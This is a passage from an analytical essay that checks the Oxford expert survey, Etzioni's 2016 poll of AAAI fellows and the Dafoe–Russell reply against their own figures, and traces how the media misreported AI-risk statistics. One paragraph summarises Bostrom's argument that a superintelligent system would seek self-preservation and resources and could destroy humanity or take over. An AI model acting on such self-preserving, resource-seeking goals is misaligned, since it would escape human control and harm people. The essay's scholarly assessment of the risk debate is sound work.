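In May 2015 the security company Sophos reported the survey on its news site, Naked Security, under the headline *1 in 5 experts believe artificial intelligence will pose an 'existential threat'*. The article gave 18% as the share of AI experts who believe this. It also stated that the Oxford researchers had surveyed 550 prominent experts, which is the number they invited, not the number who replied. The same day, another website, That's Nonsense, reported the story with a stronger claim in its headline, *18% of experts claim AI will likely lead to end of humanity*.

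But 18% is the average probability that respondents gave to catastrophe, which doesn't show how many of them expected one. The average would be 18% if all 170 respondents had answered 18%, in which case everybody would see a serious risk but nobody would think catastrophe likely. It would also be 18% if 18% of them had been certain of catastrophe and the rest had ruled it out. The newspaper version describes only the second case, which is much less plausible.

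The averages limit how many respondents can have thought catastrophe likely. With a mean of 18%, at most 36% can have put its chance at 50% or more. In TOP100, the group of most-cited researchers, Bostrom's endnote gives a mean of 7.6%. At most four of the 29 respondents can have answered 50% or more, because five such answers would push the mean to at least 8.6%. The claim that "experts believe AI will probably destroy humanity" is therefore false of at least 25 of the 29. But Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell later reported, in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, that more than half of the TOP100 respondents gave the two bad outcomes a combined chance of at least 15%.

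Naked Security did try to allow for the people who had not replied. It argued that even if all of them expected a good outcome, one in twenty prominent researchers would still be predicting the end of the world. The arithmetic is roughly right, since 18% multiplied by the 31% response rate is 5.6%, but this is again an average probability and not a share of researchers. It is a useful lower limit on the average probability across everyone who was sent the survey. The same calculation for TOP100 gives about 2%.

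The same confusion affected the survey's figures on dates. *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, a review of Bostrom's book in the December 2014 issue of Reason, reported that about 10% of AI researchers believed human-level machines would arrive within ten years. In a LessWrong thread with the same title, one reader objected that the reviewer had misunderstood the survey, in which half of the respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2022. Another reader checked the paper's graph of individual answers and found that about one respondent in ten gave an even chance by about 2020, and about one in ten gave a 90% chance by 2030. The reviewer's figure was therefore close to the truth, perhaps by accident. No such graph exists for the question on harm.

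Urban avoided the mistake. He told his readers that participants had assigned a probability to each outcome and that he was quoting the mean.

### How Bostrom and Muehlhauser used the results

Bostrom presented the survey's results more carefully in the first chapter of *Superintelligence* than the paper's abstract did. He printed the median dates for all four groups, and for the questions on superintelligence and impact he showed TOP100 beside the combined sample so readers could see the gap. He also warned that the samples were small and perhaps unrepresentative. However, he spelled out HLMI as "human-level machine intelligence", the kind of phrase he and Müller had avoided in the questionnaire.

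He also disagreed with his respondents. He thought their medians left too little probability for late dates, considered superintelligence more likely than they did to follow soon after HLMI, and gave more weight to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. So he was not using the survey to show that experts shared his view. He wrote that small samples, selection bias and above all the unreliability of subjective opinions ruled out "any strong conclusion". He drew the weak conclusion that HLMI had a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century, that superintelligence might follow fairly soon, and that there was a significant chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. He thought the topic was, at the very least, "worth a closer look".

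In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review in the journal *Futures*, Brundage (2015) quoted this passage at length and called Bostrom's treatment of expert opinion "notably clear and level-headed". The praise seems deserved, though Müller and Bostrom thank Brundage for detailed comments on drafts of the survey paper.

In a 2015 TED talk, Bostrom said that the median date respondents gave for a 50% chance of human-level machines was 2040 or 2050, depending on the group, and that nobody really knew. He described such a machine as able to do almost any job as well as an adult human. The questionnaire had asked only about "most human professions", so he was applying the respondents' dates to a stricter standard than the one they were given.

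In December 2014, Luke Muehlhauser opened a World Economic Forum article, *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, with the survey. At the time he ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. He used only the TOP100 figures and called AI scientists "divided" about the impact of HLMI. He reported that the outcome with the highest average probability was "on balance good", at 40%, and that existential catastrophe averaged 8%. He did not use the most alarming figure, the 31%, but he also did not mention that only 29 of the 100 researchers had replied. He wrote that they expected superintelligence within a few decades of HLMI, although their median estimate gave it only an even chance within 30 years.

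Muehlhauser then told readers not to rely too heavily on the survey, because AI scientists are experts at building practical systems, not at long-term forecasting. He noted that trend analysis usually beats expert opinion but is hard to apply to HLMI, which depends on unpredictable breakthroughs in algorithms as well as on hardware. He concluded that people should distrust anyone who was confident that HLMI was either near or very far away. He and Bostrom expected it later than AI scientists tended to.

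### From the survey to the case for research

Müller and Bostrom concluded that experts think superintelligence will probably come in a few decades and is "quite possibly bad for humanity", and that this "should be reason enough" to study its possible impact before it is too late.

Figures lower than 31% would still support Müller and Bostrom's call for research. If only the TOP100 researchers counted, and all 71 who did not reply had given catastrophe no chance at all, the average would still be about 2%. Governments pay astronomers to look for dangerous asteroids, though the odds of a catastrophic impact are far lower, and research costs little compared with halting AI development.

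However, the survey adds little support to an argument that works equally well at 2% and at 31%. Only answers very close to zero would have counted against the argument. The survey is evidence that many AI researchers disagreed with some critics' view that the whole subject was science fiction. But the exact figure, which is what the newspapers reported, makes almost no difference to whether the research is worth doing.

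The inference also treats opinions as evidence about the future, although Müller and Bostrom set out only to measure opinion. A commenter in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* doubted that AI researchers are the right people to ask, comparing them to bakers, whose skill at baking cakes does not make them authorities on the future of the cake industry or the health effects of cake. Another commenter replied that there seem to be no good AI forecasters to ask instead, and that any who existed would be handicapped by not knowing the subject. The baker objection applies more strongly to the answers on harm than to those on dates, because working on AI gives researchers some sense of how hard the remaining problems are but much less sense of how societies will cope with the result.

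The reasoning also has a gap, because someone could accept every figure in the survey and still say that safety research should wait until engineers know what HLMI will look like. Muehlhauser gave a reason to start early in his World Economic Forum article, where he argued that making such systems safe would probably take several decades of research and coordination, as managing climate change does. If so, work should begin decades ahead even if HLMI is a long way off. The questionnaire did not ask about this, so its figures have no bearing on his claim about how hard the problem is.

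Müller and Bostrom also made a more modest argument that does not use the survey. They knew of no compelling reason to think that progress in AI would stop, or that superintelligent systems would be good for humanity. They concluded that "we should better investigate" both superintelligence and its risks.

Critics proposed reasons to doubt the first premise. Brundage quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who suggested that exponentially growing complexity might stop machines from becoming much more intelligent than people. They might then be about as smart as humans, with quicker access to much more knowledge. But Bengio offered this only as a hypothesis and said nobody knew enough to do more than make informed guesses, so it is hardly the compelling reason that Müller and Bostrom said was missing.

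Their second premise is easier to reverse, since a sceptic can say that there is no compelling reason to expect superintelligent systems to be bad either. One could say the same of many imagined technologies, and nobody can investigate them all. The reason to investigate superintelligence in particular is the specific account Bostrom gives, later in his book, of how it would cause harm. He argues that a highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal, and that most goals would give it reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources. A system that pursued such a goal could destroy humanity as a side effect. Brundage found this a persuasive case for designing such systems with great care, but he thought the book "hardly settles" whether a single AI project could rapidly outstrip all the others and take over.

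## Etzioni's 2016 poll of AAAI fellows

Oren Etzioni did not think the Oxford survey showed what leading AI researchers believed, so in March 2016 he polled a different group. Etzioni, a computer scientist who had taught at the University of Washington, ran the Allen Institute for AI, which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen had set up in 2014. According to Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, one of the institute's purposes was to counter the message that AI could menace the human race. Etzioni therefore had a side in the dispute, as Bostrom did. But a participant in an online discussion, *Etzioni: AI will empower us, not exterminate us*, pointed out that he had co-written a widely read paper on long-term safety problems in 1994, though it was not about superintelligence.

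A few weeks before the poll, Bostrom gave a talk at AAAI's annual conference in Phoenix. In *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer (2016) described the reaction of the audience, who were mostly computer scientists. Some complained on social media that the invitation gave Bostrom credibility he did not deserve. On a panel after the talk, Etzioni got a laugh by pointing out that it contained no data, though he quickly added that this was inherent in the problem. Conitzer, an AI researcher himself, attributed the hostility to the field's history. AI had lost funding and reputation more than once after promising too much, and its researchers had learned to avoid anything that looked like hype.

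Etzioni published his own data in MIT Technology Review on 20 September 2016, in an article headlined *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*.

### His criticism of the Oxford survey

Etzioni opens the article with two alarming headlines, from the Guardian and Newsweek, and blames Bostrom's influence for many others like them. He called Bostrom an "actuarial philosopher", meaning it as a contradiction in terms, since assessing risks is a job for statistics. Yet, he wrote, Bostrom's book of over 300 pages took its data on when human-level AI would arrive mainly from one aggregate of four surveys. He complained that Bostrom gave neither the response rates nor the wording of the questions, and did not account for relying on data collected in Greece.

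Etzioni was wrong about the response rates. An endnote in *Superintelligence* gives the number of people invited and the number who answered for each of the four groups.

The complaint about wording is partly right. Bostrom quotes the definition of HLMI and the condition that science continues without major disruption, but he only paraphrases the questions about superintelligence and long-run impact. The exact wording of every question is in Müller and Bostrom's survey paper.

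Etzioni also had a point about the Greek connection of two of the four groups, which the book does not explain. Together these groups supplied 69 of the 170 responses (41%). But the larger group had only attended a conference in Thessaloniki, and just the 26 replies from the Greek AI association came from a specifically Greek group. The Greek connection also can't explain the early overall date of 2040, which the AGI enthusiasts' answers had made earlier. Etzioni mentioned neither the AGI enthusiasts nor the TOP100, the group most like the one he went on to poll.

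His remark about the book's main source of data is fair. Bostrom also cited earlier surveys and interviews with about two dozen researchers, but those are opinions as well. One interviewee, Nils Nilsson, had written AI textbooks and a long history of the field. He gave a 10% chance that machines could do around 80% of jobs at least as well as people by 2030, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2100. However, the discussion of expert opinion takes up only about four pages of the book.

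### The question and the answers

AAAI sent an anonymous survey to 193 of its fellows on Etzioni's behalf in early March. AAAI names researchers fellows for significant contributions, usually over at least ten years. Etzioni did not say whether the 193 were all the living fellows. The survey gave Bostrom's definition of "superintelligence" as an intellect that far outdoes even the ablest people "in practically every field", with social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among them, followed by the question "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

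Within about a week, 80 fellows had replied, a response rate of 41%. They apparently picked one of four options, although AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) says they may have typed in numbers that Etzioni grouped afterwards. He published only percentages, but with 80 replies these convert to exact numbers of fellows.

| Answer | Fellows | Share of the 80 replies | Share of all 193 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
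| In the next 10 years | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| In the next 10–25 years | 6 | 7.5% | 3% |
| In more than 25 years | 54 | 67.5% | 28% |
| Never | 20 | 25% | 10% |
| No reply | 113 | – | 59% |

Forty-four of the 80 respondents gave their names. They included the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, Peter Norvig of Google, and the Turing Award winner Edward Feigenbaum. Etzioni did not report which option any of them chose.

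This question describes a milestone much harder to reach than the Oxford survey's. A machine that did most jobs as well as a typical person would count as HLMI, but it would fall far short of the best human minds in practically every field. Etzioni had introduced his poll as a more accurate check on Bostrom's dates for human-level AI, but he asked the fellows when this harder milestone would be reached. The question attributed its definition to Bostrom's book, but the book's second chapter gives a slightly different one, which compares machines with humans in general rather than with the best of them.

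Fellows could not give probabilities. Someone who saw a 40% chance of superintelligence within 25 years, and otherwise expected it later, would presumably have ticked "more than 25 years". The zero in the first row therefore means that nobody's best guess was within ten years, though some of the 80 may have thought it possible.

### From 25 years to "no threat"

Etzioni's argument, including the headline, has five steps:

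1. AAAI fellows are the people to ask about superintelligence.
2. Of the 80 who replied, 74 (92.5%) answered "more than 25 years" or "never".
3. Anything more than 25 years away is "beyond the foreseeable horizon".
4. So the available data do not support predictions that superintelligence is on the foreseeable horizon.
5. So the experts do not think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity.

In the text of the article, Etzioni argues only as far as the fourth step. The fifth appears in the headline and in a subtitle with the words "few believe AI is a threat to humanity", which Dafoe and Russell quoted in MIT Technology Review. Etzioni may have written neither, since editors usually write headlines. In the text he lists the potential risk of superintelligence among "many valid concerns about AI". The magazine later changed the headline to *Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat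 as You Might Think*, the title under which AI Impacts cites the article. The softer headline has the same problem, because Etzioni did not ask the fellows about threats. The fifth step also needs the premise that a danger more than 25 years away is not a threat, which Dafoe and Russell attacked that November.

Etzioni printed three of the fellows' comments. One fellow expected superintelligence to take "centuries most likely", and another stressed that single-purpose programs were far from matching the breadth of a human mind. The third called Bostrom a "professional scare monger" and compared him to Donald Trump, a comparison Etzioni later apologised for quoting. Only this last comment concerns danger, and it is one anonymous fellow's remark about Bostrom.

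The third step is weaker than it looks. Etzioni gave no reason for putting the horizon at 25 years, which was just the last dated option in his poll. If that option had been "more than 50 years", the same reasoning would have put the horizon at 50. He also presented "beyond the foreseeable horizon" as the view of 92.5% of the respondents, but the phrase was his own. The 92.5% combines the 54 who answered "more than 25 years", and so expected machines to surpass the best human minds eventually, with the 20 who answered "never".

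The fellows knew the field, but Conitzer gave a reason to doubt that this made them good forecasters. Most AI and machine learning researchers had dismissed the work that led to deep learning until a few persistent people got impressive results from it. He concluded that the field's predictions could be far off even in the very short term. That doubt applies to predictions of late dates as much as early ones.

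Etzioni admitted that surveys have "limited scientific value" because they are sensitive to wording and to the choice of respondents. He defended using one because Bostrom had relied on the same kind of evidence. He thought it difficult to extrapolate from the current state of AI instead, without a numerical measure of how close machines were to human intelligence. Programs had beaten the best players at chess and Go, but none had scored above 60% on the multiple-choice part of an eighth-grade science exam, even after his institute offered a $50,000 prize and more than 780 teams tried. On a test of interpreting ambiguous sentences, the best score was 48%.

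### What the poll does support

Etzioni has a good case for a narrower claim than the one in the headline. Only six of the 80 fellows who replied expected superintelligence by 2041, though readers who had seen only the newspaper stories might well have thought that AI researchers expected it soon.

The sample is also less prone to selection bias than the Oxford one. AAAI fellows were not chosen for attending a conference about AGI or for being interested in Bostrom's work, and their own society sent the invitation. The response rate of 41% was lower than in the Oxford survey's two conference groups but well above the 29% of its TOP100 group, and Etzioni received almost three times as many replies from eminent researchers as the Oxford survey did.

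Non-response could hardly have overturned Etzioni's main result. For a majority of the 193 fellows to have expected superintelligence within 25 years, 91 of the 113 who did not reply (about 80%) would have to have held that view, compared with fewer than 10% of those who answered. The share who thought it would never arrive is much less certain, and could be anywhere from 10% to 69% of all 193 fellows, depending on what the non-respondents believed.

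The question named Bostrom and his book, which may still have biased the answers. A fellow who had disliked the Phoenix talk might have ticked "never" partly to express disapproval. The Oxford email to the TOP100 had also named the book, so neither poll was neutral in this respect, and there is no way to tell how much this affected the answers to either.

Etzioni was milder in interviews than in his headline. He told Carmichael (2016), in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*, that malevolent AI was "a reasonable thing to think about" over 50 or 100 years or more. In the Scientific American interview that October, he agreed that AI could possibly doom the human race, but spoke of "a thousand-year horizon or the indefinite future" and, at another point, put the existential risks "decades away if not centuries away". He did not want such long-term discussion to distract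 people from jobs and weapons.

The difference between these time spans matters because a danger a thousand years off can be left to later generations, while one 50 years off would fall within the lifetimes of many people alive in 2016. If Muehlhauser was right that making such systems safe takes several decades, some of the work on the nearer danger should start early. The poll doesn't distinguish between the two, since fellows who expected superintelligence in 2045 would have given the same answer as those who expected it in 3000.

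Etzioni later proposed watching for warning signs, which he compared to canaries in a coal mine. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists them: programs that formulate their own learning problems, fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and limited versions of the Turing test. The signs are meant to show when concern would become reasonable, which the 2016 article did not indicate. The proposal assumes that enough time would be left after the warning.

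### How the result spread

Etzioni later misdescribed the question in the Scientific American interview. Asked why he thought human-level AI was at least 25 years away, he replied that he had asked the fellows when a computer would be "as smart as people are in the broad sense". He had asked about machines much smarter than the best people. A fellow who expected human-level AI in 2035 and superintelligence in 2050 would have ticked "more than 25 years", and by Etzioni's later account she would count as expecting human-level AI to take that long. The magazine edited the transcript, so the error may not be entirely his.

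Four days after the article appeared, the bioethics news site BioEdge published a short item titled *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* (2016). BioEdge's answer, printed under the headline, was "Not much". The item gives the percentages correctly and repeats all three comments, but the fellows had not said whether superintelligence would be malign.

Carmichael, writing in the magazine Inverse, accurately described the 92.5% as those who answered "never" or more than 25 years, though he dated the poll to the summer. He added that many of the fellows would have chosen "several centuries from now" if they could, but Etzioni's article includes only one comment to that effect. Boing Boing's *Artificial intelligence won't destroy the human race anytime soon* (2016), apparently based on the Scientific American interview, had a headline that matched the data more closely than the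 original did.

By 9 November Dafoe and Russell had answered Etzioni, and Nature World News' *Artificial Intelligence* (2016) covered both sides. Its headline contradicted Etzioni's, stating that "experts warn" robots could threaten humanity's future. The article reported that more than 60% of the respondents placed superintelligence more than 25 years away. This figure reflects the 67.5% who gave that answer but omits the further 25% who said "never", which made the fellows seem less sceptical than they were.

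The original headline's claim continued to circulate after the reply. In August 2017, *the fearless side of the great debate*, a blog post on AI ethics, stated that most mainstream AI researchers thought doomsday concerns were unfounded. It cited Etzioni's article as one of two sources.

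## The reply by Dafoe and Russell, tested against the data

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered Etzioni in MIT Technology Review on 2 November 2016. Russell wrote the field's best-known textbook with Peter Norvig, and he and Norvig had both taken part in Etzioni's poll. Russell had also written the 2014 newspaper article with Hawking and others.

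Dafoe was also one of the five people behind the 2016 survey, which was complete but unpublished when the reply appeared. He and his colleagues published it in May 2017 as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* The questionnaire, available as AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, is dated 17 May 2016. It included questions about harm, one of which was whether an argument of Russell's about advanced AI pointed at an important problem. So when Dafoe criticised Etzioni for not asking about danger, he probably knew how several hundred other researchers had answered such questions. The note under the article gives only the two men's university posts and does not mention Dafoe's part in the survey.

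### Dates and danger

Dafoe and Russell's main objection, that Etzioni had asked only about dates, is correct. They wrote in MIT Technology Review that he "did not ask anyone at all" about a threat.

Russell offered himself as a counterexample, since he had answered "more than 25 years" and was worried. His case shows that the answer doesn't imply a lack of concern, but not how many of the other 53 fellows who gave it were also worried.

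The Oxford survey gives better evidence that when researchers expect human-level AI is a separate question from how dangerous they think it is. Its philosophy conference group (PT-AI) and its TOP100 group gave almost the same median date for a 50% chance of human-level machines, 2048 and 2050. Yet the average probability of existential catastrophe was 18% in the PT-AI group and 8% in the TOP100 group. Scott Alexander made the same point on Slate Star Codex the next year, adding that earlier research had found only a modest correlation between expecting AI soon and thinking it dangerous.

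Dafoe and Russell argued that if people should ignore a catastrophe because most experts place it more than 25 years away, they should also ignore the worst effects of climate change. This refutes the premise behind Etzioni's headline, that a distant danger is no threat, but it doesn't show that AI is dangerous. Scientists can measure warming and know what causes it, whereas in 2016 nobody could examine a superintelligent machine. Luke Muehlhauser had used the climate comparison more cautiously in his 2014 World Economic Forum article. He thought research on AI risk might have reached the stage of climate science in 1975, when a few scientists had assembled an initial case but there was no consensus. He thought it might also resemble research in 1980 on ozone-damaging chemicals, a problem that proved easier to solve than pessimists had feared.

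Dafoe and Russell also pointed out that Bostrom's book does not depend on an early date. Bostrom wrote that his argument assumed neither that a breakthrough was near nor that anyone could predict when one would come. This is true of his argument that superintelligence would be dangerous, but the argument for working on the problem now depends more on the date, because research done in 2016 would probably be of little use to people building such a machine in the year 3000. Even then, the exact date matters less than whether the time left is much longer than the time needed to make such machines safe, and whether anyone would notice in time that it was running out.

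Barack Obama was fairly relaxed about this in an interview with Wired. He suggested looking for benchmarks that would show general intelligence was approaching. If it was three or five decades off, he said, later generations would be able to "see it coming and figure it out". MIRI, the institute Muehlhauser had run, quoted the interview in its blog post *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016).

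Dafoe and Russell cited an example from physics against such confidence. On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist alive, dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction.

The Szilard story is a good one, but Dafoe and Russell chose it, and other stories point the other way. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a White House report that the National Science and Technology Council published three weeks before their reply, includes one. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would outplay humans at chess within ten years, and it took forty. The two stories show that eminent people misjudge dates in both directions, but we can't tell from them which mistake AI researchers were making in 2016. Szilard also had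 only an idea, and the first reactor did not run until 1942, nine years later. That may or may not be enough warning, but it is much less than the several decades that Muehlhauser thought the safety work would take.

Etzioni had also complained that gloomy predictions often leave out AI's benefits, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Dafoe and Russell called this nonsense, comparing it to telling engineers who study meltdowns that they have forgotten about cheap electricity. Their comparison works if the proposal is to study the risk. The benefits would count against a proposal to stop building AI, but neither Dafoe and Russell's article nor the Oxford paper proposed that.

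### Would the Oxford researchers have given Etzioni the same answer?

In their reply, Dafoe and Russell also made the stronger claim that Etzioni's results are "entirely consistent" with the Oxford survey. As evidence, they wrote that more than half of the Oxford respondents gave dates over 25 years away for even a 50% chance of human-level machines. This is right, since the overall median was 2040, about 27 years after the survey, and seven people ticked "never". The TOP100 median was 2050.

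But those dates are for HLMI, and Etzioni asked about superintelligence. The Oxford survey has no date for superintelligence, so one has to be estimated from two sets of answers. A researcher who gave the TOP100 median answer to every question would put the chance of HLMI at 10% by 2024 and 50% by 2050. She would put the chance of superintelligence at 5% within two years of HLMI and 50% within 30 years. Etzioni's 25-year period ran from March 2016 to 2041.

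Suppose her probabilities rise in straight lines between these points, starting from zero in 2013 for HLMI. The table shows how likely she should think superintelligence is by 2041.

| When HLMI arrives | Chance | Average time left until 2041 | Chance that superintelligence follows in that time | Chance of both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By 2024 | 10% | 22.5 years | 38% | 3.8% |
| Between 2024 and 2041 | 26% | 8.5 years | 15% | 4.0% |
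| After 2041, or never | 64% | none | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | | about 8% |

She gives superintelligence about an 8% chance by 2041. With one box to tick, she would not choose a date within 25 years.

The straight lines are a guess, but her answer would be the same whatever the shape of the curves. She doesn't reach 50% for HLMI until 2050, so she can't give it more than 50% by 2041. She also can't give superintelligence more than a 50% chance of following in the time left, which is under 30 years. Together, these limits give superintelligence at most a 25% chance by 2041. This assumes that superintelligence wouldn't follow sooner after HLMI if HLMI came early. If it did, the limit would be higher, though still no more than 50%. Etzioni's definition of superintelligence was also stricter than the Oxford wording, since it covered practically every field rather than most professions, which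 would lower her estimate.

Each figure is the median answer to a separate question, so any one respondent may not have given this exact set of answers. But the calculation shows which option a typical TOP100 researcher would have ticked, and Dafoe and Russell were right that most of the fellows ticked the same one.

The same method can be applied to the Oxford survey's AGI group, the enthusiasts whose median dates for a 50% and a 90% chance of HLMI were the earliest of the four groups. Their median estimates were a 10% chance of HLMI by 2022 and 50% by 2040, then a 15% chance of superintelligence within two years of HLMI and 90% within 30. Together these imply about a 22% chance of superintelligence by 2041. Even a typical AGI enthusiast would therefore have ticked "more than 25 years", so Etzioni's poll could not have distinguished her from a typical TOP100 researcher, although she thought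 superintelligence by 2041 nearly three times as likely.

The answer "more than 25 years" could hide even larger differences. A fellow who gave superintelligence a 1% chance by 2041 and a fellow who gave it 20% would both have ticked that box. If both also thought superintelligence would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the first would put the chance of catastrophe from a superintelligence built by 2041 at one in 1,000, and the second at one in 50. Most people would want a serious research effort against a one in 50 chance of catastrophe within a generation, but some would not bother at one in 1,000. Etzioni would have published the same table whether all 54 fellows who ticked the box resembled the first fellow or the second.

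### The fellows who answered "never"

Dafoe and Russell only alluded to the quarter of the fellows who thought superintelligence would never come, by remarking that Etzioni's headline "could just as easily have been" that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable. They may have meant this as a joke, but their version is also wrong. The 75% are the fellows who chose any answer other than "never", and people can expect something without thinking it inevitable. Some Oxford respondents, for example, gave years for the lower probabilities but ticked "never" for 90%.

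The share of "never" answers also looks much higher than in the Oxford survey, where 4% ticked "never" at the 50% mark and 16.5% at the 90% mark. But those answers were about HLMI, a much easier milestone than superintelligence.

The closest Oxford question was about superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI, and at least half of the TOP100 respondents gave that a 50% chance or less. Some of them may have thought that if superintelligence hadn't come by then it never would, in which case "never" would have been a reasonable answer to Etzioni. The Oxford answers are therefore consistent with almost any share of "never" up to about half. Etzioni's 25% is within that range, but so are 5% and 45%, so the agreement is very weak evidence.

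Russell did argue against the "never" view later, in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. In a passage reprinted in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), he was surprised that AI researchers themselves now claimed that superintelligent AI was impossible. His example was a Stanford report of September 2016, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, whose 17 authors included Etzioni. They had written that superhuman robots were not on the horizon "or probably even possible". Russell also answered the writer Kevin Kelly, who held that "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. Russell replied that, by the same reasoning, humans are not smarter than chimpanzees either, and that this does not help the chimpanzees.

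IEEE Spectrum published an article by Russell, adapted from the book, under the title *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. Whoever chose that title accepted that many experts were not worried. Dafoe and Russell's headline, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, had left the opposite impression. AI Impacts cites their article under an even broader title, with "the Experts" in place of "We".

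### "At least 15 percent"

Dafoe and Russell relied on one statistic to show that experts were worried. They wrote that more than half of the TOP100 respondents saw a "substantial (at least 15 percent)" chance that human-level machines would be bad or extremely bad for humanity.

Müller and Bostrom printed only group averages for this question, so Dafoe and Russell must have used the individual answers, which are no longer on the PT-AI results page. With 29 respondents, "more than half" means at least 15 people, so the claim is that the median was 15% or higher. The published mean was 21%, but three answers of 82% and 26 of 14% would give the same mean and make the statistic false. Such a split is far-fetched, so the statistic is probably right, but the published figures don't prove it.

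The median was probably somewhere from 15% to just under 20%. If more than half of respondents had answered 20% or more, Dafoe and Russell would surely have used that higher, rounder number instead of 15%.

Whether this makes the respondents "worried" depends partly on what the word means. A researcher who gives a bad outcome a 15% chance gives a neutral or good one 85%, and could reasonably call herself an optimist. She might also have put all 15 points on "on balance bad" and none on catastrophe. Dafoe and Russell named both outcomes in their sentence, but the article's headline is about existential risk alone, for which the survey's average estimate was 8%.

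Dafoe and Russell wrote that Bostrom had surveyed the 100 most-cited AI researchers, but they also left out that 71 had not replied. They called Etzioni's survey instrument inferior to Bostrom's. That is a fair criticism of the questions, since Bostrom asked for probabilities and asked about harm, but Etzioni had the larger sample of eminent researchers.

### Etzioni's response and the White House report

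MIT Technology Review printed a short response from Etzioni below the article, also dated 2 November. He listed three points he thought all of them agreed on. The first was that nobody should make personal attacks. He apologised for quoting the comparison to Donald Trump, and said he had emailed an apology to Bostrom, who had accepted it.

Etzioni's second point was that scientists should assess claims about AI risk using data, and that his article had offered "unique data". Dafoe and Russell had not quite agreed, because they thought Bostrom's book had succeeded by explaining how things could go wrong, which is an argument rather than data. Etzioni did not say how data on dates could settle a question about danger. He also did not dispute the 15% statistic or defend his 25-year horizon. He wrote that they still differed on many details and that "time will tell".

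The third point was that the media had misrepresented the implications of Bostrom's work. Etzioni added that the White House report had partly eased this concern.

That report's statements about timing are closer to Etzioni's view than to the newspapers'. In the covering letter, Obama's science adviser John Holdren and chief technology officer Megan Smith called it "very unlikely" that machines would match or exceed broad human intelligence within 20 years. The National Science and Technology Council wrote that its technology committee agreed with the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. A footnote gave the range of expert opinion as 2030 to "centuries from now".

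"Very unlikely" is hard to reconcile with the Oxford survey. With the same linear interpolation as before, the TOP100 medians imply a nearly 30% chance of HLMI by 2036, and the whole sample's medians imply about 40%. Differing definitions may explain part of the gap, because the Council meant a machine as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks, which is more than most professions require.

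The Council nevertheless cited the Oxford survey, some pages later, as an example of useful research. It reported that half of the AI researchers surveyed gave human-level AI at least an even chance by 2040, which is the median for all respondents. The TOP100 group's median was later. The Council also said that 80% believed human-level AI would eventually be achieved, but that number is not in Müller and Bostrom's paper. The nearest figure is the 83.5% who named a year for a 90% chance, which is a much stricter test than believing it will eventually happen. For a 50% chance, 96% named a year.

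The Council concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence should have "little impact" on policy for now, because the government should do almost exactly the same things whether or not the fears were justified. These included investing in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage their challenges. Etzioni could therefore find the report reassuring, while MIRI, which wanted more research on the risk, called the result "very promising".

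MIRI's post also quotes what professional societies had told the White House that summer. Sven Koenig, writing for the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, said that most experts thought superintelligence was decades away and might never come. Stephen Smith, writing for AAAI, which had sent out Etzioni's poll, said that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence as Bostrom described it, and that "false perceptions of threat" should not hold research back. In the same submission, he asked the government to fund a new discipline of AI safety engineering.

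## The 2016 survey of machine learning researchers: method and dates

Before Dafoe answered Etzioni, he, Grace and three co-authors had tried to survey everyone who published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, two leading conferences on machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. They contacted 1,634 researchers, and 352 (21%) answered between 3 May and 28 June 2016. The survey reached far more working researchers than either earlier poll. The Oxford survey had 29 replies from its most-cited researchers, and Etzioni had 80 from AAAI fellows.

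The questionnaire took about 12 minutes, and the team paid people to complete it. To keep it short, they gave each person a random subset of the questions. Most respondents got a direct question about HLMI, while a smaller group got questions about occupations instead. Everyone who reached the section on short-term tasks saw four of the 32 tasks. The number of answers therefore varies a lot between questions. More than 200 people answered the questions about an intelligence explosion, but only 24 gave a date for AI beating the best players of the video game StarCraft 2.

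According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the invitation email did not mention the survey's content or goals. This was an improvement on the Oxford email, which named Bostrom's book. The opening page, which AI Impacts reproduces in its printout of the questionnaire, described a study of "progress in artificial intelligence" and did not mention danger. People who found that subject silly or dull could still leave before the first question.

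The Future of Humanity Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Open Philanthropy Project (now Coefficient Giving) funded the survey. All three were worried about advanced AI. The Future of Humanity Institute was Bostrom's own institute, three of the paper's five authors had posts there, and the paper thanks him for inspiring the work. So this survey, like the other two, came from people who had a side in the dispute.

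### A stricter definition

The team kept the Oxford survey's term, HLMI, but changed its meaning. In their version, HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

| | Oxford survey | 2016 survey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What machines can do | Most human professions | Every task |
| How well | At least as well as a typical human | Better than human workers |
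| At what cost | Any | Less than human workers |

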